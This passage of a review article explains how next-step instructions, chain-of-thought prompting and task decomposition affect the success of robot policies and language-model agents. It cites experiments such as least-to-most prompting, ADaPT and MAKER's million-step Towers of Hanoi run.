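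Chen and colleagues tested what the resulting policy could do with good instructions by having a person watch the robot and change the command when necessary. The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the person could use any type of command. With only one type allowed, every type of detailed command worked better than the ordinary task label. Coordinates worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the policy didn't need to recognise the object's name. Motion commands worked best on tasks involving spatial relations.

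Subtask commands, which are the most similar to the next-step instructions in the simulated kitchens, were not the best type in any category, though they were reliable for familiar parts of a task. In one example, a robot had to put a hammer on a towel but kept reaching for a toy vegetable. Google's Gemini 3.0, acting as the coach, detected the error. A coach limited to subtask commands could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. A coach that could use motion commands told it to move right and up to the hammer's handle.

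Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 in a similar way. They divided recordings into segments and described each segment's subtask in detail. They also randomly left out parts of the prompt during training so that the model could later work with any combination of them. At inference time, a coach's command takes the place of those descriptions in the prompt. The policies in the simulated kitchens had a comparable advantage, because Tao and colleagues wrote every next-step instruction in the same format as the single-skill instructions used in training.

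Ai and colleagues also tested whether robots could follow instructions that contradicted their training data, in which robots cleared tables by putting dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in the trash. When asked to do the reverse, the earlier models struggled, apparently because they repeated the sorting they had learned, while π0.7 did much better. A next-step instruction often has to overcome this kind of habit, since a stalled policy is by definition not doing what the scene requires.

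These comparisons don't prove that varied instructions alone made π0.7 coachable, because it also differs from π0.5 and π0.6 in its training recordings, its use of subgoal images and its memory of earlier frames. Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of varied commands. In one experiment, they kept the policy and the coach the same and changed only which types of command the coach could use. The coach did better with the full range than with subtasks alone.

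### Telling a missing step from a missing skill

The direct test of whether an agent already has the skill is to return it to the state where it stopped, ask for the next step in words familiar from its training, and repeat this several times. If it completes the step reliably, it had the skill. OpenWAM provides some indirect evidence that an agent can have the skill before it is coached. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on coached successes, which goes beyond prompting, but left the part that produces movements unchanged. Its success rate without a coach still rose from 47.4% to 59.3%.

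A failed test is harder to interpret. The skill may really be absent. Jeong and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to pour from a cup when it can only pick up and place things. But the policy may instead be ignoring its instructions or responding badly to one wording, as in the experiments described earlier. In Shi's air fryer experiment, the 5% success rate would have looked like a missing skill if testing had stopped there. The robot that failed to reach for the hammer when asked could make the necessary movement, but it lacked a reliable link between the word "hammer" and the object on the table.

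It therefore makes sense to try several wordings, including simpler motion commands, before concluding that a skill is missing. But simpler commands leave less for the policy to do, and someone who says "left", "down" and "close the gripper" at the right moments is operating the robot by voice. To limit this, Chen and colleagues made their human coach wait at least two seconds between commands. Even so, the near-perfect results depended on a person recognising the objects, noticing the errors and choosing the corrections.

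## Is this the same effect as chain-of-thought prompting?

In the coaching experiments, a person or a second model gave the robot its next step. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out the steps itself, which can also turn near-certain failure into frequent success without further training. The two effects overlap when the model could have worked out the missing step from the information it already had. If the step depends on a fact the model doesn't have, reasoning can't supply it, and the agent needs outside help or has to observe its environment.

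### From explained examples to agents

In the early 2020s, people often adapted a language model to a task by putting a few solved examples in its prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept the examples but added reasoning to their answers. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In the ordinary version, the answer is simply 11, while the chain-of-thought version first works out that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought six more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the chain-of-thought example it wrote out its reasoning and reached the correct answer, 9. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the success rates of the largest GPT and PaLM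 models.

Wei and colleagues also tried the method on requests to a robot. In one example, a user asks for something that isn't a fruit. The model first reasons that an energy bar would do, then lists commands to find the bar, pick it up, find the user and put the bar down. Its reasoning does part of a coach's job by selecting which of the robot's skills to use and on what.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, this raised the success rate of an OpenAI model from 17.7% to 78.7%. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, the rate rose from 0.2% to 57.6%, although the phrase contains no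 information about letters or names.

One of their results shows that the effect of a prompt's wording can easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase raised success from 12.7% to 54.8%, but asking for the final answer in a different way raised it to 54.3% without any reasoning. On MultiArith, the phrase produced a large gain with either way of asking.

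*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model divides a problem before solving it. Suppose the task is to join the last letters of "think, machine, learning". One prompt shows the model how to split the task into steps, first "think, machine" and then the full list. A second prompt shows how to build each answer on the previous one. The first two words give "ke", and adding the last letter of "learning" gives "keg". Software inserts each answer into the prompt before the next step. The team tested 500 lists of each length, with two solved examples in each prompt.

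| Solved examples in the prompt | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 84.2% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 83.0% | 74.0% |

The zeros in the first row are much stronger evidence of failure than the one in the Lumine case study. After 500 failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.6%, compared with 45% after five. Prompting can therefore help a model succeed at a task it would otherwise almost always fail, at least when the task is to manipulate text.

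The difference was even larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Zhou and colleagues used its hardest version, where the correct sequences are longer than those in the training set. Chain-of-thought prompting translated 16.2% of commands correctly, no better than the 16.7% for prompting with answers only, while least-to-most prompting translated 99.7% correctly. Both methods used the same 14 explained translations, but least-to-most prompting added eight examples of how to split a command. In an example from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), the model handles "look around right thrice and walk twice" by translating "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and finally "walk twice".

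Those eight examples gave the model a rule for splitting commands as well as more steps to work through. The rule is easy to state because a grammar of only 20 rules generates every SCAN command. No such rule exists for word problems, and least-to-most prompting raised the success rate on GSM8K only from 60.9% to 62.4%.

*Decomposed Prompting* (2022) separates the two jobs further. One prompt describes only the procedure, and each subtask goes to another prompt with its own examples. For the word lists, the first prompt might read "split the list into words, find the last letter of each, join the letters", and three more prompts would each show how to do one of these steps. If a subtask is still too hard, another prompt can divide it again. Some agents similarly use one model to plan and another to act.

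*ReAct* (2022) extended written reasoning to agents. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions an agent can take and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of texts it can write, a ReAct agent chooses at each step from the larger set

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

A ReAct prompt for a kitchen agent might include an example in which the agent writes "plates are usually in a cabinet" and opens a cabinet. When it finds only cups, it writes "I should try the next one" and opens another. A written thought changes only the agent's context, while an action also changes the environment and produces a new observation. The version of Lumine that writes its own guidance works in much the same way.

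### Why written steps add computing power

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it writes the first token. When the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model can use all its layers again to build on it. With $L$ layers and $T$ intermediate tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from roughly $L$ to roughly $L(T+1)$.

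Suppose five cups change places many times and a model has to give each cup's final position. Writing down the order of the cups after every move breaks the problem into easy steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a mathematical version of this problem if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the number of moves. The paper also proves that, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, such a transformer can't solve it for arbitrarily long sequences of moves without intermediate tokens.

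They also trained small transformers on the problem. One version learned to write each intermediate order of the cups before answering. Another was trained to predict the same orders as extra targets, but never wrote them down and read them back. Both versions learned from the same facts, but only the first could use its own results as input for further steps, and only the first solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy stayed mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions.

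How much the model gains depends on how much it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out this relationship for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most, with no known reasoning problem that benefits |
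| Proportional to $n$ | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time, if any power is allowed |

The last two rows follow from a result about the number of steps. If $t(n)$ is the number of intermediate tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

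The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. A transformer can solve all of them with that many tokens. A Turing machine can reproduce anything the transformer does in about $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the number of tokens is unlimited, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

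These theorems describe idealised transformers. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention, which lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, gives equal weight to every position it selects. They also slightly change how the network normalises its numbers. Li and colleagues allow different network weights for each input length. Both teams prove that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them.

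The theory does explain one of the more puzzling experiments by Wei and colleagues. They had models write one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, then give the answer. The models did about as well as with no extra text. Li and colleagues point out that the benefit comes from feeding a result back in as new input. A dot is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it can't carry a result forward.

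But least-to-most prompting did much better than chain-of-thought on SCAN, even though both methods let the model write intermediate steps. The difference must have come from the content of the examples rather than from serial computation.

### Added computation and added information

Suppose $E$ is some fact about the environment, $c$ is the context, $\theta$ are the weights and $z$ is the reasoning the model writes. The model produces $z$ from $c$ and $\theta$, with some randomness, so for an ideal observer who already knows both, reading $z$ does not change the probability of the fact:

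$$P(E \mid c, \theta, z) = P(E \mid c, \theta)$$

Unlike ideal observers, real models work out only some of what follows from the prompt and what they learned in training in one pass through their layers. Chain-of-thought lets them work out more. An instruction from someone who knows the kitchen can change the right-hand side itself, because it makes $c$ more informative.

Suppose an agent has to set the timer on a toaster oven with two unlabelled knobs, one for the timer and one for the temperature. If nothing in the images or in the model's training favours either knob, the agent will choose correctly half the time, however long it reasons. A person can tell it that the timer is on the right, or it can find out by turning a knob and watching what happens. ReAct therefore helps in two ways, because its thoughts add computation and its actions bring in new information.

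It isn't clear how much the thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of ReAct on sequential tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. Performance depended on how closely the solved examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on mixing reasoning with actions or on what the written guidance contained. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect performance. In those tests, at least, much of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from information people had put into the examples.

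Selecting a skill may or may not have the same effect as chain-of-thought prompting. In the simulated kitchens, the croissant goal already listed both steps, and CoachSI's coach could tell from the camera images which one was next. The next-step instruction gave the policy little information that an ideal observer couldn't have worked out, so a policy that could write and use its own reasoning might have found the step alone. The reasoning version of Lumine apparently did something like this in the game's storyline. For the single-image agent, a written thought also served as memory, because it kept information from screens the agent could no longer see.

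### Two test cases

In word problems, the model could have derived the missing step itself, since the question contains every fact it needs. Zhou and colleagues found that their model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed with least-to-most prompting when a person wrote out the correct subproblems. The person did only the planning and added no new facts.

If that is all the help consists of, a better model should not need it, and later results fit this. The 2022 model solved 16.4% of GSM8K problems without examples and 62.4% with least-to-most prompting. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved 88.6% when given only the problem. Its developers had probably trained it on many similar problems, so it had already learned what the prompt used to supply.

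*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) describes an experiment by Khojah and colleagues that gives an example of a step the model can't derive. Language models wrote 221 Python functions from real software projects, each from a description of what the function should do. The experimenters added five kinds of text to the prompt in every possible combination, for 32 prompts per function. These included an instruction to think step by step and the function's signature, which specifies its arguments. The description may not determine the arguments, but the tests call the function in a fixed way, so a function that calculates correctly but takes the wrong arguments still fails.

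Only the function signature and a pair of input-output examples clearly raised the number of correct functions. The instruction to think step by step had no statistically significant effect on correctness. This is what we would expect if the models could reason well enough but lacked a fact. However, the differences were small overall, and a list of available software packages did not help significantly, even though it also gave the models information. The models may have been able to guess the packages, or may not have needed them.

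A task can belong to either case, depending on the model. Lumine's instruction to hit the iron ore before collecting it is new information for a policy that has never seen mining. A large language model that has read guides to the game could work it out. But no model can deduce which of two bagels the user wants if nothing in the context indicates it.

### Where asking for reasoning helps

If chain-of-thought mainly adds serial computation, it should help most on problems that need many sequential steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracing the steps of an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

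Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam that ranges from history to physics, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Questions about common sense and reading comprehension showed almost no gain. The team also separated planning, such as turning a question into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Chain-of-thought mostly helped with execution, where an external solver program did better. An agent that can run code therefore often has a better way to do such calculations.

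These results give little reason to expect large gains from reasoning on tasks like those where the kitchen robots stalled, which depended more on choosing the next step than on long calculation. But the results come from questions with text answers, and few of those questions require a model to track a changing scene.

A more recent paper on spatial reasoning, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), suggests that the effect can still be large for some models. At one level of its test, asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, many models did worse because the reasoning interfered with the required answer format. Mistral-7B's share of validly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Agents face the same risk, because a harness has to parse an action before executing it.

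### The falling value of "think step by step"

Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of thought before answering, so telling such a model to reason asks for something it already does. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this instruction on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, each asked 25 times per prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, "Think step by step" raised the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3% and lowered that of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3%. Responses took 20% to 80% longer.

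Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0. Some of that gain arose because the comparison prompt told models to answer directly, which suppressed the brief reasoning that many of them did when given no instruction either way. Reasoning also made some of them less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

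Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with eight prompting techniques and ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models run without built-in reasoning, a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 4.41 points. More elaborate versions, such as asking for a plan first, showed no statistically significant improvement over the simple one. On four models with reasoning turned on, no technique raised accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

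Reasoning still improved accuracy, though asking for it in the prompt had become redundant. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 12.74 points and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 2.10. Increasing the reasoning allowance eightfold added at most another 2.10 points, so most of the benefit on these questions came from the first stretch of reasoning.

Preet and colleagues also tested two ways of adding text without adding information. Repeating the question several times did not help. Having the model write a background document and then answer with it in context reduced accuracy by 2.95 points.

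Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, can now hurt performance. In 2022, they raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to Kojima and colleagues. Pushkin and colleagues ran the same test on three newer models, using one to 16 examples from the dataset.

| Model | Best result with worked examples | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
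| Mathstral-7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematical reasoning, lost almost ten points when it was given examples written by people. With examples it wrote itself, it scored up to 83.6%, or up to 85.5% if it wrote them after the prompt "Let's think step by step". Both scores are slightly below its scores with the matching prompts and no examples. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that the human examples distracted the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. Llama, a general-purpose model, still gained a lot from either kind of prompt. All three are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

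### Is other help in the prompt losing its value too?

Some popular techniques supply neither facts nor extra computation, and there is little evidence that they work. The same Wharton laboratory told six models to act as experts on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports no consistent gain. Offering a model a tip or threatening it didn't reliably help either, according to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. The laboratory recommends task-specific instructions instead.

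Telling a model something it would otherwise have to work out should help less as models improve, though not necessarily at the same rate everywhere. Rudyk and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families on 218 of the Python functions. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gains from structured prompts shrank or became losses. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from examples, and the results for Mistral's models were mixed. Robot policies may be at an earlier stage, since the ones in the simulated kitchens weren't trained to choose their own next step until CoachSI fine-tuned them.

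Information in the prompt should stay useful for longer. A model may need less of it after learning the facts in training or if it can look them up, but it still has to get them from somewhere. The best direct test would be to give the same facts to several generations of a model and measure whether the gain shrinks. Rudyk and colleagues came close to running this test, but they left the function signature out of their replication to make room for other techniques.

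There is evidence that information still helps strong models. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gained almost 20 points on robot tasks after going through one successful episode, which showed it movements it could hardly have deduced from the goal.

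## Who should divide the task, and how finely?

With least-to-most prompting, the model divides the problem itself, while the coaches in the simulated kitchens worked from a ready-made list of steps. Both approaches can help, but dividing a task makes success more likely only if the pieces are easier than the whole, or if something checks them and repeats the ones that fail. In experiments with text-based agents, it worked best to let the agent try first and divide only the parts it couldn't do.

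### Why division alone changes nothing

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent completes each with probability $p$, regardless of how the other steps went. It then completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. For five steps at 80% each, this is $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$. Giving the agent five separate instructions instead of one improves this result only if it raises $p$.

Now suppose that something detects each failure and the agent can retry the failed step once. Each step then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, and the whole task with probability $0.96^5 \approx 82\%$. Retrying the whole task once would raise its success rate only to 55%, because the second attempt has to get all five steps right. Division therefore helps only if it makes the steps easier or lets someone check and repeat them. Some steps can't be retried, for example when a robot drops an egg and breaks it.

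*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) measured how much recovering from failed steps helps an agent when its initial plan stays the same. The agent did long household tasks in a simulator, starting from plans by GPT-4o. When a step failed, a language model judged whether the step mattered, then looked for a missing earlier step, then for a workaround. This raised success from 24.9% to 36.5% on one of the benchmark's two test sets and from 22.1% to 31.2% on the other. However, the agent had exact information about the objects it had seen, and it reviewed a finished plan only if the task had actually failed, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to determine for itself.

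Real checks are sometimes wrong. *LADDER* (2026), a robot benchmark, tests whether vision-language models can tell from images that a subgoal is complete. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 correctly classified 97.8% of the unfinished subgoals but only 54.0% of the finished ones. A coach with these error rates would rarely move on too early, but it would often ask the robot to repeat a finished subgoal.

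### Plans that the agent can't carry out

Whoever divides the task has to know which steps the agent can perform. In an early experiment with language models as planners, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, 2022) showed GPT-3 and Codex the steps for one household task, then asked for the steps for another. The plans were plausible, but only 18% were executable in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Some used actions the simulator doesn't have, such as "microwave the chocolate milk". Others left out a step obvious to a person, like opening the fridge before taking out the milk. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) gives a similar example from a later system, which could tell an agent to pick up a sponge from a closed cabinet.

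Huang's team had the model write one step at a time. Software replaced each step with the most similar action the simulator allowed, and the model continued from the replacement. With this method and a better-chosen example in the prompt, 79% of plans were executable, but human judges found the new plans correct somewhat less often. An executable plan can still be useless, for instance if it has the agent wander around the house.

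According to *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), SayCan, another planner from 2022, chose its steps based on what the robot could execute. Inner Monologue, from the same year, added feedback from the scene to the planner's prompt so the plan could change during the task.

### A person, a planner model or the agent itself

A person is a good choice to divide the task when the procedure is well known. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, points out that people can build in checks for errors that models tend to make. But a fixed list of steps can't adapt to the particular case. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), replacing a robot's trained planner with a fixed sequence of instructions made the robot perform up to 30% worse than the base policy. The sequence had no instructions for recovering from mistakes.

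People do much better when they can watch and respond. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a robot carried out an expert's step-by-step instructions almost flawlessly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse as the planner because it lacked a sense of the physical situation. In *π0.5* (2025), the robot model did best when it chose its own steps, even better than when an expert human chose them. GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, was the worst planner. The second-best version received no steps while it was running, but its training had included examples of subtasks, so training can apparently provide much of the benefit of dividing tasks.

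These results suggest that a planner has to match its executor, the part of the system that carries out the steps. In *GHOST* (2026), a robot's success at folding towels rose from 40% to 90% after the team trained its planner on 25 recordings from the robot instead of on human demonstrations. The executor was the same in both cases and had not been trained on towel folding. But the improvement came from training the planner, so it doesn't show that better prompting would achieve the same.

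*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) is closer to a test of prompting. It describes Pigey, a planner that directs robot skills without further training. On 30 real-robot tasks and a simulated benchmark, the same skills succeeded far more often under Pigey than when people prompted them directly. Most of the gains came on tasks limited by reasoning rather than movement. Pigey also checks results, recovers from failures and chooses between π0.5 and a separate program for planning grasps, so dividing the task accounts for only part of the gain.

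Using one model to both plan and act is simpler, but the model has to be good at both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested, on long tasks, a vision-language-action model that reasons about its own steps. It reached progress scores of up to 44%, and the team found its planning more limited than that of their separate reasoning model.

Speed is another reason to have one model divide the task and another carry it out. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a game agent that Google DeepMind built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that can react quickly enough to play. In one setup, the larger Gemini Pro acts as a slower instructor. Every few steps, it looks at the recent video, gives SIMA 2 an instruction and writes a summary for its own next turn, so that it can remember events that are no longer in the video. In one demonstration, the pair worked out from a diagram how to build a campfire,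 collected wood and stone, and built it. In another, a user began by telling the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction, and it did.

SIMA Team give no success rates for this pair, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does or how much the instructor adds. They did test Gemini models without training them on gameplay. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Gemini Pro succeeded on only 7.0% of tasks and Flash-Lite on 3.2%, so a strong planner could not replace a trained executor in these tests.

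### Telling a bad plan from bad execution

If a planner writes a correct plan with probability $q$, and the executor completes a correct plan with probability $e$, the system succeeds with probability about $q \times e$. The final success rate alone doesn't show which factor is low. In *Socratic Planner*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2024) scored the plans separately. Their method has GPT-4o ask and answer its own questions about the subtasks, their order and the objects involved before it writes a plan. They compared it with two other prompts in a simulated household, using the same executor and no replanning.

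| Planning method | Planning accuracy | Tasks completed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-questioning | 25.9% | 9.0% | 0.35 |
| Chain-of-thought | 23.4% | 7.7% | 0.33 |
| Self-questioning | 43.4% | 14.6% | 0.34 |

The last column, which divides tasks completed by planning accuracy, hardly changes. Task completion rose in proportion to planning accuracy but stayed at about a third of it because of failures in execution. If the pattern continued, even perfect plans would raise success to only about 34%.

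The plan scores also show that the simple arithmetic is limited because it counts all steps as equally hard. Planning accuracy with self-questioning was higher on cleaning tasks (79%, average length 7.5) than on the shorter tasks that involved examining an object (40%, average length 2.3).

More recent benchmarks also separate planning from execution. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) recommends looking for the problem in the executor when an agent plans well but rarely succeeds. *LADDER* tested planning on still images, separately from robot movement. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 produced exactly the right plan 90.3% of the time but chose a valid next subgoal only 76.6% of the time. Most models did worst at keeping track of the scene. Still, once the robot system included checks on its subgoals, failures due to the planner made up only 7.1% in the benchmark's analysis. Half of the failed runs completed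 no more subgoals after using 28% of their budget, much like the stalled robots in the kitchens.

A planner and an executor can also fail because they interpret the same observation differently, or because the plan has little effect on the executor. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how the two described the same observation in grid puzzles, where the true state is known. In failed runs, their descriptions often differed by more than the random variation in either one's answers. If the planner's description puts a box on the left and the executor's puts it on the right, a sensible instruction can lead to a wrong move. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the planner sent a robot points to move through, but these hardly affected its actions because the camera images and the instruction had much more influence.

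Something similar happens when one language model both plans the task and carries it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents could drift away from a plan they had announced. Much of the gap between plan and execution closed when the agent declared which of four types of plan it was using and software then ran the task with a program designed for that type. The models still didn't reliably choose the best type for the task.

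### Dividing only after the agent fails

A planner that writes all the steps in advance must predict which ones will be difficult. Finding a mug may take one look at the counter or a search of every cabinet. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for this prediction by dividing a task only after the agent has failed at it.

1. The executor tries the whole task until it writes "task completed" or "task failed", or runs out of turns.
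2. If it fails, a planner splits the task into a few steps, usually three to five. It joins them with AND if all of them must succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough.
3. Each step goes to the executor as a new task. If the executor fails again, the planner splits that step further, up to a maximum depth.

For the task "put a clean mug on the desk", the planner might first separate finding the mug from cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner splits only that step, into the alternatives "find a mug on the countertop" and "find a mug in the cabinet". The executor never gets detailed instructions for steps it can already do.

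The team compared this with several other methods on 134 AlfWorld games, 100 requests in a simulated online shop called WebShop, and 200 tasks in TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft recipes. The table below includes three of those other methods, and every method in it used GPT-3.5 and the same executor.

| Method | AlfWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division (ReAct) | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
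| Fixed plan written in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Repeated attempts at the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Division after failure | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

The fixed plan made no difference on AlfWorld and almost halved success on WebShop, where a single impossible step could ruin the whole attempt. Repeating the whole task used about as many model calls as ADaPT but helped little or not at all. Reflexion, in which the agent writes itself feedback before each new attempt, did better, with success rates of 57.5% on AlfWorld, 35% on WebShop and 32% on TextCraft. It still did worse than ADaPT. ADaPT's gains on AlfWorld and TextCraft are too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker on WebShop, where it gained 12 points over no division on 100 requests, with a p-value of about 0.1 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

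ADaPT also divided harder tasks further. On TextCraft recipes with two levels of ingredients, success rose from 26.9% to 78.2%, and successful runs used an average depth of 1.9, where 1 means no division. With three levels, success rose from 1.8% to 38.7%, at an average depth of 2.8. In another test, an executor whose prompt contained only examples of basic actions succeeded in 3.3% of AlfWorld development games alone and 41.7% with ADaPT. Division can therefore greatly improve the results of an executor that fails at almost every whole task, if it is reliable at the smaller steps.

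The planner can also be a different model. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, succeeded on its own in 20.4% of those games, and in 43.3% when GPT-3.5 divided the tasks it failed. Dividing tasks only after a failure might also avoid the losses from constant coaching in the simulated kitchens.

ADaPT relies on the executor to detect its own failures. If the executor wrongly writes "task completed", ADaPT doesn't divide the task. Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's judgements closely matched the real outcomes in these environments, which describe the result of every action in text. A robot has to judge from images, which is harder. The method also assumes that a failed first attempt does no harm, which isn't true if, for example, an agent buys the wrong sofa.

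### One move at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went to the opposite extreme and divided a task into the smallest possible steps from the start. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would have a probability of about $10^{-456}$ of making all of them without an error.

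Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which software passes to the next call. For each move, the system collects answers until one is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If the model is right with probability $p > 0.5$, and all its errors produce the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

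$$p_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The probability of completing $s$ moves without error is this number raised to the power $s$. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The team used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the system made every move correctly.

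Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. When the team tested 10,000 moves twice, no move was wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one of the million moves, the vote would probably have chosen that wrong answer. To reduce this risk, the system discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong.

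The calculation can also guide how finely to divide the task. If each call made $m$ moves, all of them would have to be right for the vote to count, which multiplies the cost by about $1/p^{m-1}$. At an error rate of one in 1,000 moves, the factor is only 2.7 for calls of 1,000 moves, but 22,000 for calls of 10,000. Fairly large pieces would therefore be acceptable if the model were as reliable at the end of a long answer as at the beginning, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that reliability falls as the context grows.

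The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt already contained the strategy, so the system didn't have to work out the steps. Each call needs only the disk positions and the last move from the previous one. The strategy allows exactly one right move at each step, so software can count votes by comparing text. The team chose the puzzle to study reliable execution, and a short computer program would solve it without a language model.

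By contrast, nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take to find out why a company's sales fell. Two good analyses may share no sentence, so votes are hard to count, and a mistaken assumption about the market could affect every vote. Meyerson's team acknowledge that their method would have to handle unknown numbers of steps, different types of step and answers that don't match exactly. An early version that also divides the problem gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but those problems have exact answers too. Physical tasks add another difficulty. A robot can use votes to choose which object to pick up, but more votes can't undo a mistake such as knocking over a glass.

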